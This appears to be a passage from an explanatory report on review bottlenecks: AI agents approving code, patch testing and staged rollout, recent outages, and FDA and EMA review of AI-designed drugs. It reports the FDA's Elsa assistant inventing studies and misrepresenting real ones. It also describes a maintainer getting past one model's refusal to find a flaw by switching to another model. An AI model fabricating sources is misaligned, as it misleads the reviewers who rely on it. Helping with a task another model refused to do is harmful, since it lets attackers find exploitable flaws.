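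The volume of code makes that approval harder to do well. Anthropic's engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spent the same number of hours reviewing it, each line would get an eighth of the review time. Clinton cites Amdahl's law as the reason reviews and other security processes had to speed up too.

Anthropic released Claude Ship in November 2026. According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), its agents review pull requests, fix problems in them and approve them under policies. In the policy, a team decides in advance which changes an agent may approve, so nobody has to approve each one. The agent then acts autonomously, even if the policy covers only small changes.

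Other parts of the service automate routine work. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that fix failed tests, respond to reviewers' comments and resolve conflicts with other changes. A developer can hand over these tasks and still make the final decision.

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). In early December the service was still in beta and less than two weeks old, too new for results comparing its approvals with those of human reviewers.

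Human approval can also be a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and suggests that this kind of review can become a habit. It also reports that auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without asking, did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Anthropic benefits when customers use its agents more. The 97% approval rate may also have been right, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users also shipped about 25% more pull requests, which people or automated systems then have to review.

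The same habit would be dangerous for patches. If 38 of every 100 patches that pass the tests are wrong, as with Claude Code in the 2025 experiment, a reviewer who approved 97 of the 100 would let through at least 35 wrong ones. A team could check for this by adding a few known-wrong patches to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers reject.

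## Testing and installing patches under time pressure

After a maintainer approves a fix for release, a machine stays open to attack until a person or an automatic updater installs it. Many organisations have their administrators test the release first. These administrators also have limited capacity for review, and faster discovery of vulnerabilities gives them more patches to test and less time for each.

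### Why organisations test patches first

Suppose the maintainer of the image viewer fixes its flaw by rejecting any file whose stated width doesn't match its data. The patch is correct and passes the project's tests. But an insurance company has 20 years of scanned claims, and one of its old scanners wrote slightly wrong widths into every file. After the update, the company's staff can't open the claims from that scanner.

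No vendor can test a patch with every combination of hardware, settings and other software that its customers use. A customer's administrator therefore installs the patch on a few test machines that resemble the real ones, restarts them and checks that the programs people depend on still work. If they do, the administrator chooses a time when an interruption would do little harm, prepares a way to restore the old version, and updates the rest of the machines.

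Testing and installing a patch can take weeks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials cited to CyberScoop. Testing accounts for an unknown part of that time, and some of the rest is spent finding the affected machines and waiting for a suitable moment to patch them.

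### How soon attacks begin

Google's analysts measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025, which means the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

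Installing patches promptly can still prevent attacks despite this average. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and the timing can vary widely among them. If attackers exploited half of these flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be −7 days, but quick installation would stop every attack on the second half. Most of the fall in the average came by 2024, before AI agents were much good at writing exploits, so AI can't be the main cause.

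Most victims may still have time to install a patch even when the first attack comes early. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other web systems, leaked a day before their planned disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The first attempts to exploit them dated from October 17, four days before the patches, but mass activity began only shortly after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On release day, one security company was already seeing attacks, while another, Huntress, had seen none among its customers by 10 a.m. Eastern Time (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). An administrator who installed the patches that morning could still have been ahead of most attackers.

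Administrators had a second urgent patch to deal with that day. Brotli, Google's compression library, had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server by sending it malformed data. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, includes Brotli. The dates come from Zorz (2026), *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, and Rojas (2026), *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*.

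| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | A fix enters Brotli's public code, with no release and no security warning |
| October 21 | The Node.js maintainers disclose the flaw and release patched versions |
| October 26 | The security company ELLIO reports attacks that use a published exploit |
| By November 6 | CISA confirms the attacks and orders federal civilian agencies to install the patch |
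| November 10 | The agencies' deadline |

Administrators had five days between the disclosure and the first of these attack reports. An organisation that took the median 43 days would have finished on December 3.

The video tool FFmpeg, .NET and many other programs also use Brotli, so administrators who had installed the Node.js patch still had to triage the other copies, finding each one and working out whether it ever handled untrusted data. Some older versions of Node.js will never get a fix, so their users have to move to a newer version, which takes more testing than a small patch.

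### What a public fix reveals

The Brotli fix was visible for almost eight months before the announcement. Anyone who understood the change could have attacked software whose users had no fixed release to install. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches for similar gaps, where maintainers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in the version people download. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says his scans have returned thousands of results. He doesn't say what share of them has been confirmed, so the number of exploitable gaps may be much smaller.

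Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argues that AI has made such clues far more dangerous. Open-source developers often discuss a fix in public before releasing it, and they could once count on a few days without attacks. In an account that Willison (2026) quoted in August 2026, Madhavapeddy said his website had recently begun receiving suspicious requests about ten minutes after a patch was posted for discussion. He took this as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could also find the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. When one model, Claude Fable, refused the task, he switched to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such a refusal gives little protection as long as attackers can make the same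 switch.

The ten-minute figure is weak evidence by itself because it comes from one website, automated scanners constantly probe websites, and a probe is not a successful attack. The experiment with his own agents is more convincing, although a maintainer can recognise a correct answer more easily than a stranger can. Other results are consistent with his. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

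If a hint is enough for attackers, keeping the details secret protects users less, and each extra day before the release is more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. Anthropic decided to shorten its disclosure periods for similar reasons. A project can also prepare its fix in private and publish the code and the release together, but then fewer people can check the fix beforehand. curl did the opposite with its minor flaws, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that this is riskier than it would have been a few years ago.

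A quick patch release is of limited use if administrators hear about it late. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks. He publishes fixes without one in the meantime, so companies that use CVE records to check their machines may miss them.

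### Which patches cannot wait?

Administrators can skip careful testing of patches for a few dangerous flaws and keep it for the rest. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to sort flaws this way. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists its four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four.

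At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. That leaves staff far more time for testing than a three-day deadline for every flaw would. But the ranking relies partly on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so if attackers exploit a flaw before CISA lists it, an agency that follows only the ranking may treat the flaw as less urgent than it is.

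### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. The company sends it small data files several times a day to keep up with new attack techniques. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

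The crash occurred because the new file required Falcon to examine 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory outside the permitted range, and Windows shut down. Earlier files had never made real use of the 21st value, so previous tests had not exposed the mistake. CrowdStrike's automatic tool for checking new files also had a bug and failed to reject this one.

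CrowdStrike then sent the file to everyone at once. Some customers had chosen to stay on older versions of Falcon so that others would run into any problems first, but that setting did not cover data files. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines were crashing each time they started, often too early to download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online six days later. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages and letting customers control when they arrive.

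### The outages of November 2026

More than two years later, a series of failures renewed the worry that companies were installing changes too fast. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe the main ones:

- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world. The company traced the problem partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
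- On November 13, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the US for more than four hours.
- On November 16, a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase.
- On November 17, an internal update interrupted several Apple services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information.

The US government and the affected companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

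The NSA's outage is the case most clearly tied to patching. The agency said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after patching prompted by October's PHP alert. The two statements are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

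It is less certain that haste was to blame. The PHP fixes had been out for 27 days by then, long enough for a good deal of testing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a report that the banks and the NSA had blamed hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. That report came from the Washington Sun and cited three anonymous sources, according to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). Rushed patching is a real danger in general, and former security officials warned of it in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the November outages are poor evidence of how often haste causes failures, because most have no public link to urgent security patches.

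### Staged rollout and rollback

A company can use a staged rollout to install patches quickly without risking every machine at once. Software installs the patch on a small share of machines, then checks, for example, whether they restart and whether programs crash more often than usual. If the checks pass, the software continues with a larger group. If they fail, it stops and, where possible, restores the old version on the machines it has already changed.

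Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and receives a patch that crashes every one of them. If it updates them all at once and each takes 15 minutes to repair by hand, the repairs will take 2,500 hours. It could instead update 100 machines first, another 900 four hours later, and the remaining 9,000 a day after the start. If the machines crash immediately, the company can stop the rollout at 100, and the repairs will take 25 hours. Staging would also have reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update. A first stage of 1% of the machines that crashed would have been 85,000 machines, which is still a serious failure.

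Some defects take longer to appear.

| When a machine crashes | Machines that have the patch when the first group crashes |
|---|---|
| Immediately after installation | 100 |
| 6 hours after installation | 1,000 |
| 2 days after installation | 10,000 |

In the last two cases, rollback can save all but the first 100, because the later groups have at least four hours before they crash. Installing in groups doesn't provide that warning if the defect depends on an outside event, because the event affects every group at once. Microsoft's hidden defect seems to have been of this kind, since the company had been installing the network fix for months before it contributed to an outage.

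The first group of machines to receive a patch also has to resemble the rest. If a patch fails only on the 2% of machines with a certain printer driver, a random group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but a group of the IT department's newest laptops might include none.

These stages delay a good patch by 22 hours for the average machine, compared with updating everything at once. That delay was acceptable for the Node.js flaw, because the first reports of attacks came five days after disclosure. For the PHP flaw, mass attacks started almost immediately, so a company would have had good reason to shorten the stages to an hour or so. Rolling back a patch also carries a risk, because the old version still contains the vulnerability.

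People accepted this kind of automation long before AI agents existed. Microsoft added automatic updates to Windows in 2000, and Google's Chrome browser has updated itself since its launch in 2008. Engineers decide in advance how large each group of machines is, what the health checks measure and how many failures should stop the rollout. Someone approves the release once, and the software then applies the rules to millions of them without further approval. The software does not assess whether a patch is correct, so its speed does not depend on trusting an AI model's output.

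### Where staging does not work

Staging needs many similar machines, some of which can fail without serious harm. A hospital may have only one scanner of a certain type, so it can't try the patch on a small group first, and a failure during treatment could injure a patient. The manufacturer usually has to test the patch on the device before the hospital may install it. US regulators generally don't need to review a change that only improves a device's security, but the manufacturer still has to check that the device works safely afterwards.

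Many patches for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines, take effect only after a restart, and restarting a controller can mean stopping the plant. Some plants stop for maintenance only once a year or less, so a patch can wait for months after the operators have tested it. A few kinds of software can accept some patches without a restart.

The operators of such systems can reduce the danger while they wait by disconnecting a machine from the internet, letting it communicate with only a few others, or switching off the function that contains the flaw. If they have a spare machine, they can patch that first, move the work over to it and then patch the original. A machine still has the flaw until it is patched, and each of these steps takes time from people who know the equipment well enough to avoid interrupting its work.

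## Drug regulators and AI-designed medicines

A new medicine, like a patch for a hospital scanner, needs testing before people depend on it, but the testing takes years. AI tools can now propose candidate drugs much faster than chemists used to, so some people predict that drug regulators will be the next reviewers to fall behind. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a drug in people and, later, whether the company may sell it.

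### What the FDA reviews, and when

After testing a candidate in the laboratory and in animals, a company applies to the FDA for permission to begin human trials. The agency has 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers. If it finds one, it can impose a clinical hold, which blocks the trial until the company has dealt with the problem. If the FDA does not object, the trial may start after the 30 days, provided an ethics board has also agreed.

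A drug trial can proceed if the FDA leaves its application unread, whereas a vulnerability report sent to curl waits in the queue. FDA staff with too many applications would therefore have to read each one less carefully or impose more holds to gain time.

The trials usually have three phases. Phase I tests safety in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase II, researchers look for a suitable dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

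If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency first takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete enough to review. For novel drugs, it then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* adds that the FDA may take three more months if the company sends major new material.

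The table compares these times with the length of the trials. The trial figure is an average for cancer drugs, taken from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, which puts a cancer drug's chance of passing all three phases at less than 5%.

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Application to begin human trials | 30 days | Reading evidence |
| Phases I to III | 10.8 years | Recruiting, treating and following patients |
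| Application to sell | 8 months (priority) or 12 months (standard) | Reading evidence |

If the FDA did all its reading instantly, a cancer drug with a standard review would complete these stages about 9% sooner. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too, because nobody has sped up the trials.

### Reading evidence and gathering it

More reviewers or better software can shorten the time spent reading applications, but they cannot show within a month what a drug does to patients over a year. A regulator can shorten the time spent gathering evidence only by asking for different evidence, for example by accepting a change in tumour size instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This allows an earlier decision but leaves more doubt about whether the drug helps.

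Evidence gathering has slowed recently. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between trials. In summer 2026, the US government announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up trials, but Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, doubts that it will be enough.

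### How far AI-designed drugs have come

Few of the drugs in human trials came from AI. An analysis cited by the software vendor IntuitionLabs found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%. The website AIplusInfo puts the number at more than 173 by early 2026 but gives no source. Counts differ partly because companies use the label "AI-discovered" for any drug that involved AI, whether it helped a little with one step or produced almost the entire design.

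*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the best-known study of the question, examined the drugs of companies founded around AI. It found a success rate of 80–90% in phase I, compared with 40–65% historically, and about 40% in phase II, similar to the historical rate.

The phase I figure is based on 24 molecules, 21 of which succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 96%, though even the low end is above the historical range. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements. Bender and colleagues also object, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, that most AI programmes work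 on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Roland's more recent figures partly resolve these doubts. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, checked that each programme had involved AI and compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes from companies of the same size. The AI programmes succeeded 75% of the time in phase I, much more often than the others, and about as often as the others in phase II. This group was also small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

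Both studies therefore suggest that AI helps design molecules that people can tolerate. Success in Phase II depends more on whether the biological target matters to the disease, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, and AI has not yet noticeably improved the choice of target. Good design doesn't guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after two deaths that IntuitionLabs attributes to the treatment. The biotech company Recursion shelved three drug candidates in May 2025, and none of its AI-discovered compounds had reached the market, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

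#### Has a regulator approved one?

No regulator is known to have approved a drug that AI designed from scratch. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, write that a limited number of "AI-assisted" drugs have reached approval, but that category is much looser. It can include baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that the company BenevolentAI identified with its software as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

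The next borderline case is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the drugmaker Takeda. Its original developer designed it with Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations of molecules, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. The FDA has given it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

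### Rentosertib, from design to phase III

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the clearest example of a drug whose target and structure both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes the design process. Insilico's software analysed biological data from patients' tissue and picked out a protein called TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring. A second system generated molecules that might block the protein and refined them based on their predicted properties. Chemists still had to make and test the promising ones. Choosing the target, then designing and improving the final candidates, took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

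Human trials began in 2021, and people tolerated the drug well in the first phase. Insilico then ran a small phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. For 12 weeks, patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. Doctors measured how much air they could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

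The result is encouraging but far from proof. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap. Some patients also stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. IntuitionLabs quotes the published paper's caution that AI-discovered drugs had so far failed in phase II about as often as others.

Insilico Medicine announced a phase III trial of rentosertib on July 7, 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). On September 9, the company said that the first patient had received a dose and called the trial the first phase III trial of a drug designed with generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Large trials in this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, so results are unlikely before 2028.

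AI saved roughly three years at the start of this project. The human trials have already taken about five years, and the largest is only beginning. More regulatory staff could not have shortened the 12 weeks of treatment.

### Are these drugs overloading the FDA?

There is no sign so far that AI has caused a surge in drug applications. An increase caused by AI should appear first in applications to begin human trials, because every new candidate needs one. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* counts 1,960 of these for 2025, up about 6% from the 1,855 in the FDA count for 2024. That rise includes all causes and is far smaller than the doubling at curl.

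Applications to sell novel drugs have not increased much either. The next table uses the FDA's performance report, in which fiscal years end on September 30. The 2025 figures are preliminary.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to sell novel drugs | 73 | 75 |
| Decided on time, of those decided or overdue | 65 of 69 | 22 of 22 |
| Review goals met | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
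| Common planning meetings ("Type B") scheduled within 60 days (goal: 90%) | 80% | 83% |
| Replies to companies about clinical holds within 30 days (goal: 90%) | 91% | 89% |

The 75 applications in 2025 equal the average of the previous five years. The FDA missed two review goals in 2025, both because of a single late decision in a small category. It has more trouble scheduling meetings with companies, but it was already missing its target for scheduling them in 2024.

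One category of work did grow sharply. Companies sent the FDA 1,667 requests for manufacturing changes that need its permission first, a third more than the five-year average. These requests concern drugs already on sale, so AI-designed candidates can't have caused the increase.

#### The 2025 job cuts

The FDA's most visible capacity problem is staff loss. In spring 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare drug reviewers, but many other employees retired early or left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and that drug developers were finding it harder to deal with.

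Decisions on new drugs nevertheless stayed mostly on schedule. Only two of the 53 novel drugs and biological products approved in 2025 took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted them for review, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. In both cases, the agency had extended the deadline to assess new material. The FDA's main drug centre approved 46 novel drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024 and 37 in 2022 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). By July 7, 2026, it had approved another 24, up from 19 at the same point in 2025 (Van Arnum, 2026, *Mid-Year Review*).

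These figures could hide some strain. At the end of September 2025, only six months after the cuts, 26 of that year's 30 standard applications for novel drugs were still under review. A count of approvals also leaves out drugs that the FDA rejected or has not yet decided on, and meeting a deadline doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the application. The performance report doesn't cover reviews of applications to begin human trials, where AI-designed drugs would add work first. In a separate report on generic animal drugs, the FDA said that staff departures and technical problems had left a gap in its performance data.

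Money is less of a limit for the FDA than for volunteer projects. Drug companies pay fees to the agency, including more than $4 million for a typical new application, so more applications bring more income. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in these fees in fiscal 2025 and carried $414 million forward, some of it as a normal reserve. The fees and public funding together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. But experienced reviewers take years to train, and the agency can't hire them as quickly as it lost them.

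#### How large could the increase be?

AI-designed drugs are forecast to overload regulators, but nobody has yet observed this. A rough calculation suggests the overload is some way off, at least for applications to sell drugs. If 173 AI programmes are in trials and a third of them lead to an application within 10 years, they would add about six applications a year, an increase of 8% on the number the FDA received in 2025. Assuming a third is generous, since Khairil and colleagues put a typical candidate's chance of approval at 8–12%.

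The calculation leaves out programmes that have not started yet, and their number could grow quickly if AI lowers the cost of finding good candidates. The FDA would then face many more applications to begin trials within a few years. But each trial needs money, doctors and patients, and these would limit the number of applications to sell drugs long before those applications reached the FDA.

An AI-designed drug doesn't necessarily take longer to review than any other. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery, since the agency judges a drug by its test results, regardless of how it was discovered. The guidance covers AI that produces evidence about safety, effectiveness or quality. For example, a company might use a model to decide which trial participants are at low risk of a dangerous side effect and can go home after a dose. The company would have to define what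 the model decides, estimate the risk based on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a mistake would be, and test the model to a standard that matches that risk. Checking this adds to the reviewer's work. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA has received more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016.

### Elsa and the FDA's own use of AI

In June 2025 the FDA also introduced Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for all its staff, including reviewers. Staff may use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code for databases, help review trial plans and suggest which factories to inspect first. The agency said the model is not trained on the confidential data that companies submit.

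Elsa's role in these uses is limited. In December 2025 the FDA added agent tools, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Staff may use them to arrange meetings, review applications, check reviews, monitor drugs on sale, and help with inspections. Their use is optional, and the agency said they include human oversight. The FDA reported that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa by then.

In July 2025 CNN reported, from interviews with current and former FDA officials, that the agency's AI tool, Elsa, had invented studies, misrepresented real ones, and given wrong answers when employees asked how many drugs had a certain kind of label. The officials found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but said they had to check everything else. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and then-commissioner Marty Makary said nobody had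 to use it.

A reviewer can easily catch an invented study by looking it up, but has to read the original reports to notice that a summary leaves out three cases of liver damage. If reviewers read all the reports, the summary saves them little time, and reviewers who skip them may come to rely on the summary too much.

There is little evidence that AI saves drug reviewers time. When the FDA announced an early trial of AI in May 2025, it quoted an official who said that tasks which used to take three days now took minutes, but this is one person's account of selected tasks. Approval dates might not reflect faster reading, because reviewers work to fixed deadlines and could use the extra time to read more carefully or cover for colleagues who have left. A better measure would be the staff hours needed for each type of application, which the FDA already tracks, as long as someone also checked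 for missed problems.

### Priority vouchers

The FDA tried to reduce some of the delay by reviewing selected drugs first. Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme in June 2025. It promised a decision in about one to two months instead of 10 to 12, with specialists from different fields working closely together on each application, according to the American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program*. To qualify, a drug had to fit "U.S. national health priorities", according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

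The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the first awards, to nine companies, on October 16, 2025. The first approval came on December 9, for a product meant to strengthen domestic antibiotic manufacturing. At least 18 products had received a voucher when Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, criticised the programme in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. He argued that the agency should first work out which parts of a review it could speed up.

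There is a reasonable case for such a programme. Part of a ten-month review is waiting, for instance while a statistician finishes another application or a company answers a question. A team that works on one application together can remove much of that waiting without reading any less. But the team can't spend those hours on other companies' applications, which may wait longer, as less severe bugs would under the severity ranking that Stucke studied.

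Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, thinks the promised time is too short for a thorough review. He called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", though he also saw some merits in the programme (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). The consumer group CSPI (2026) objected in a letter that the selection had become political and that the rushed timeline endangered consumers.

BioSpace's *Stakeholders want Makary’s voucher program paused* reports that Representative Jake Auchincloss wrote that the voucher approvals were made "almost wholly" by the FDA's political leaders, not its usual reviewers. If he is right, the programme changed the order in which drugs were reviewed and also took the final decision away from the people with experience in making it.

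By November 2026 the FDA had quietly shelved the programme (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Makary had resigned by then. On December 1, Sara Brenner again became acting head of the agency (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

### How the European Medicines Agency works

In the European Union, national authorities decide whether a clinical trial may start. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new medicines before companies can sell them. It has up to 210 days for a standard assessment and 150 for an accelerated one. These limits exclude the time the company takes to answer questions, so the whole process often takes about a year.

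The EMA shares the work of reviewing medicines with national agencies. Two teams, usually from different national agencies, assess the application, and a committee with members from every EU country then votes on a recommendation. The European Commission makes the legally binding decision. Sharing the work gives the EMA more reviewers than it employs, although the national agencies have limited staff too.

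The EMA has taken a similar approach to AI in its own work. In September 2024 it published principles for regulators' use of language models, under which staff should be careful about what they enter and check the output. In 2025 it introduced Scientific Explorer, a tool that helps European regulators search earlier decisions and scientific advice. A search tool is easier to check than a summary because it leads the reader to the original document. Japan's regulator has gone further by creating the post of Chief AI Technology Officer, according to Roland.

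European regulators have also accepted AI as an aid to measuring trial results. In March 2025 the EMA's committee endorsed AIM-NASH, a tool that helps a pathologist judge inflammation and scarring in liver samples. The FDA accepted it in December 2025. Trials have often used several pathologists to read these samples because they tend to disagree, and the tool lets one pathologist give more consistent readings. The pathologist still makes the final judgement, and patients still need months of treatment before there is a second sample to read.

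### Acting on less evidence in an emergency

In a crisis, waiting for full evidence may lead to more deaths than acting without it. US law already has a procedure for such cases, emergency use authorisation, which keeps people in charge of each decision.

The health secretary first has to declare that an emergency justifies such authorisations. The FDA can then authorise a particular product if four conditions hold:

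- The disease or threat is serious or life-threatening.
- The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, a much higher standard than "may be effective". An authorisation is also temporary, and the FDA can revoke it if the conditions for it no longer hold or if public health requires it.

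The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast regulators can review an application in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on November 20, 2020, and the FDA authorised their vaccine 21 days later. Their main trial had enrolled about 44,000 people since July, and the virus was spreading so widely that enough of them caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. The FDA still insisted on a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, which faster recruitment could not shorten.

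Baricitinib shows the same limit for an idea that came from AI, since finding the candidate took only a small part of the time it took to reach approval. BenevolentAI's researchers proposed it for COVID-19 in early February 2020. The FDA authorised it in November, after a trial with about 1,000 patients, and fully approved it for this use in May 2022.

Acting early can also go wrong. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, on very limited evidence. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work and could cause heart problems.

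The EU has no exact equivalent of the FDA's emergency use authorisation for medicines. For the COVID-19 vaccines, it used conditional approval, which requires companies to complete the missing studies and must be renewed every year. The EMA also read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The European Commission approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 10 days after the FDA authorised it.

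### Why a wrong approval is harder to undo than a wrong patch

Unlike an open-source project, which can choose to let software merge a patch, the FDA cannot let software approve a drug. US law gives the power to approve drugs to the health secretary, who delegates it to FDA officials, and one of them has to decide that the evidence meets the legal standard. A company can challenge the decision, and Congress can question the people responsible for it. An AI tool could draft the whole review, but under current law an official would still be responsible for the decision.

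The harm from a mistake is also harder to reverse with a drug than with a software patch. A company can often roll back a faulty patch within hours of the first crash. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in 5,000 may look safe in a trial with 1,000 people. Doctors might prescribe it for years before anyone notices the harm, and withdrawing it doesn't heal the patients it injured.

An ineffective drug can be even harder to detect than a harmful one. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019, that trial found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company objected and was entitled to a hearing, so the approval lasted until April 2023.

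The FDA often relies on such later studies to correct an early decision. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many were behind schedule or overdue. If AI helps regulators approve drugs sooner on less evidence, these studies become more important, but they still have to gather evidence from patients as slowly as the original trials did.

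## Sharing the reading with AI: evidence from breast-cancer screening

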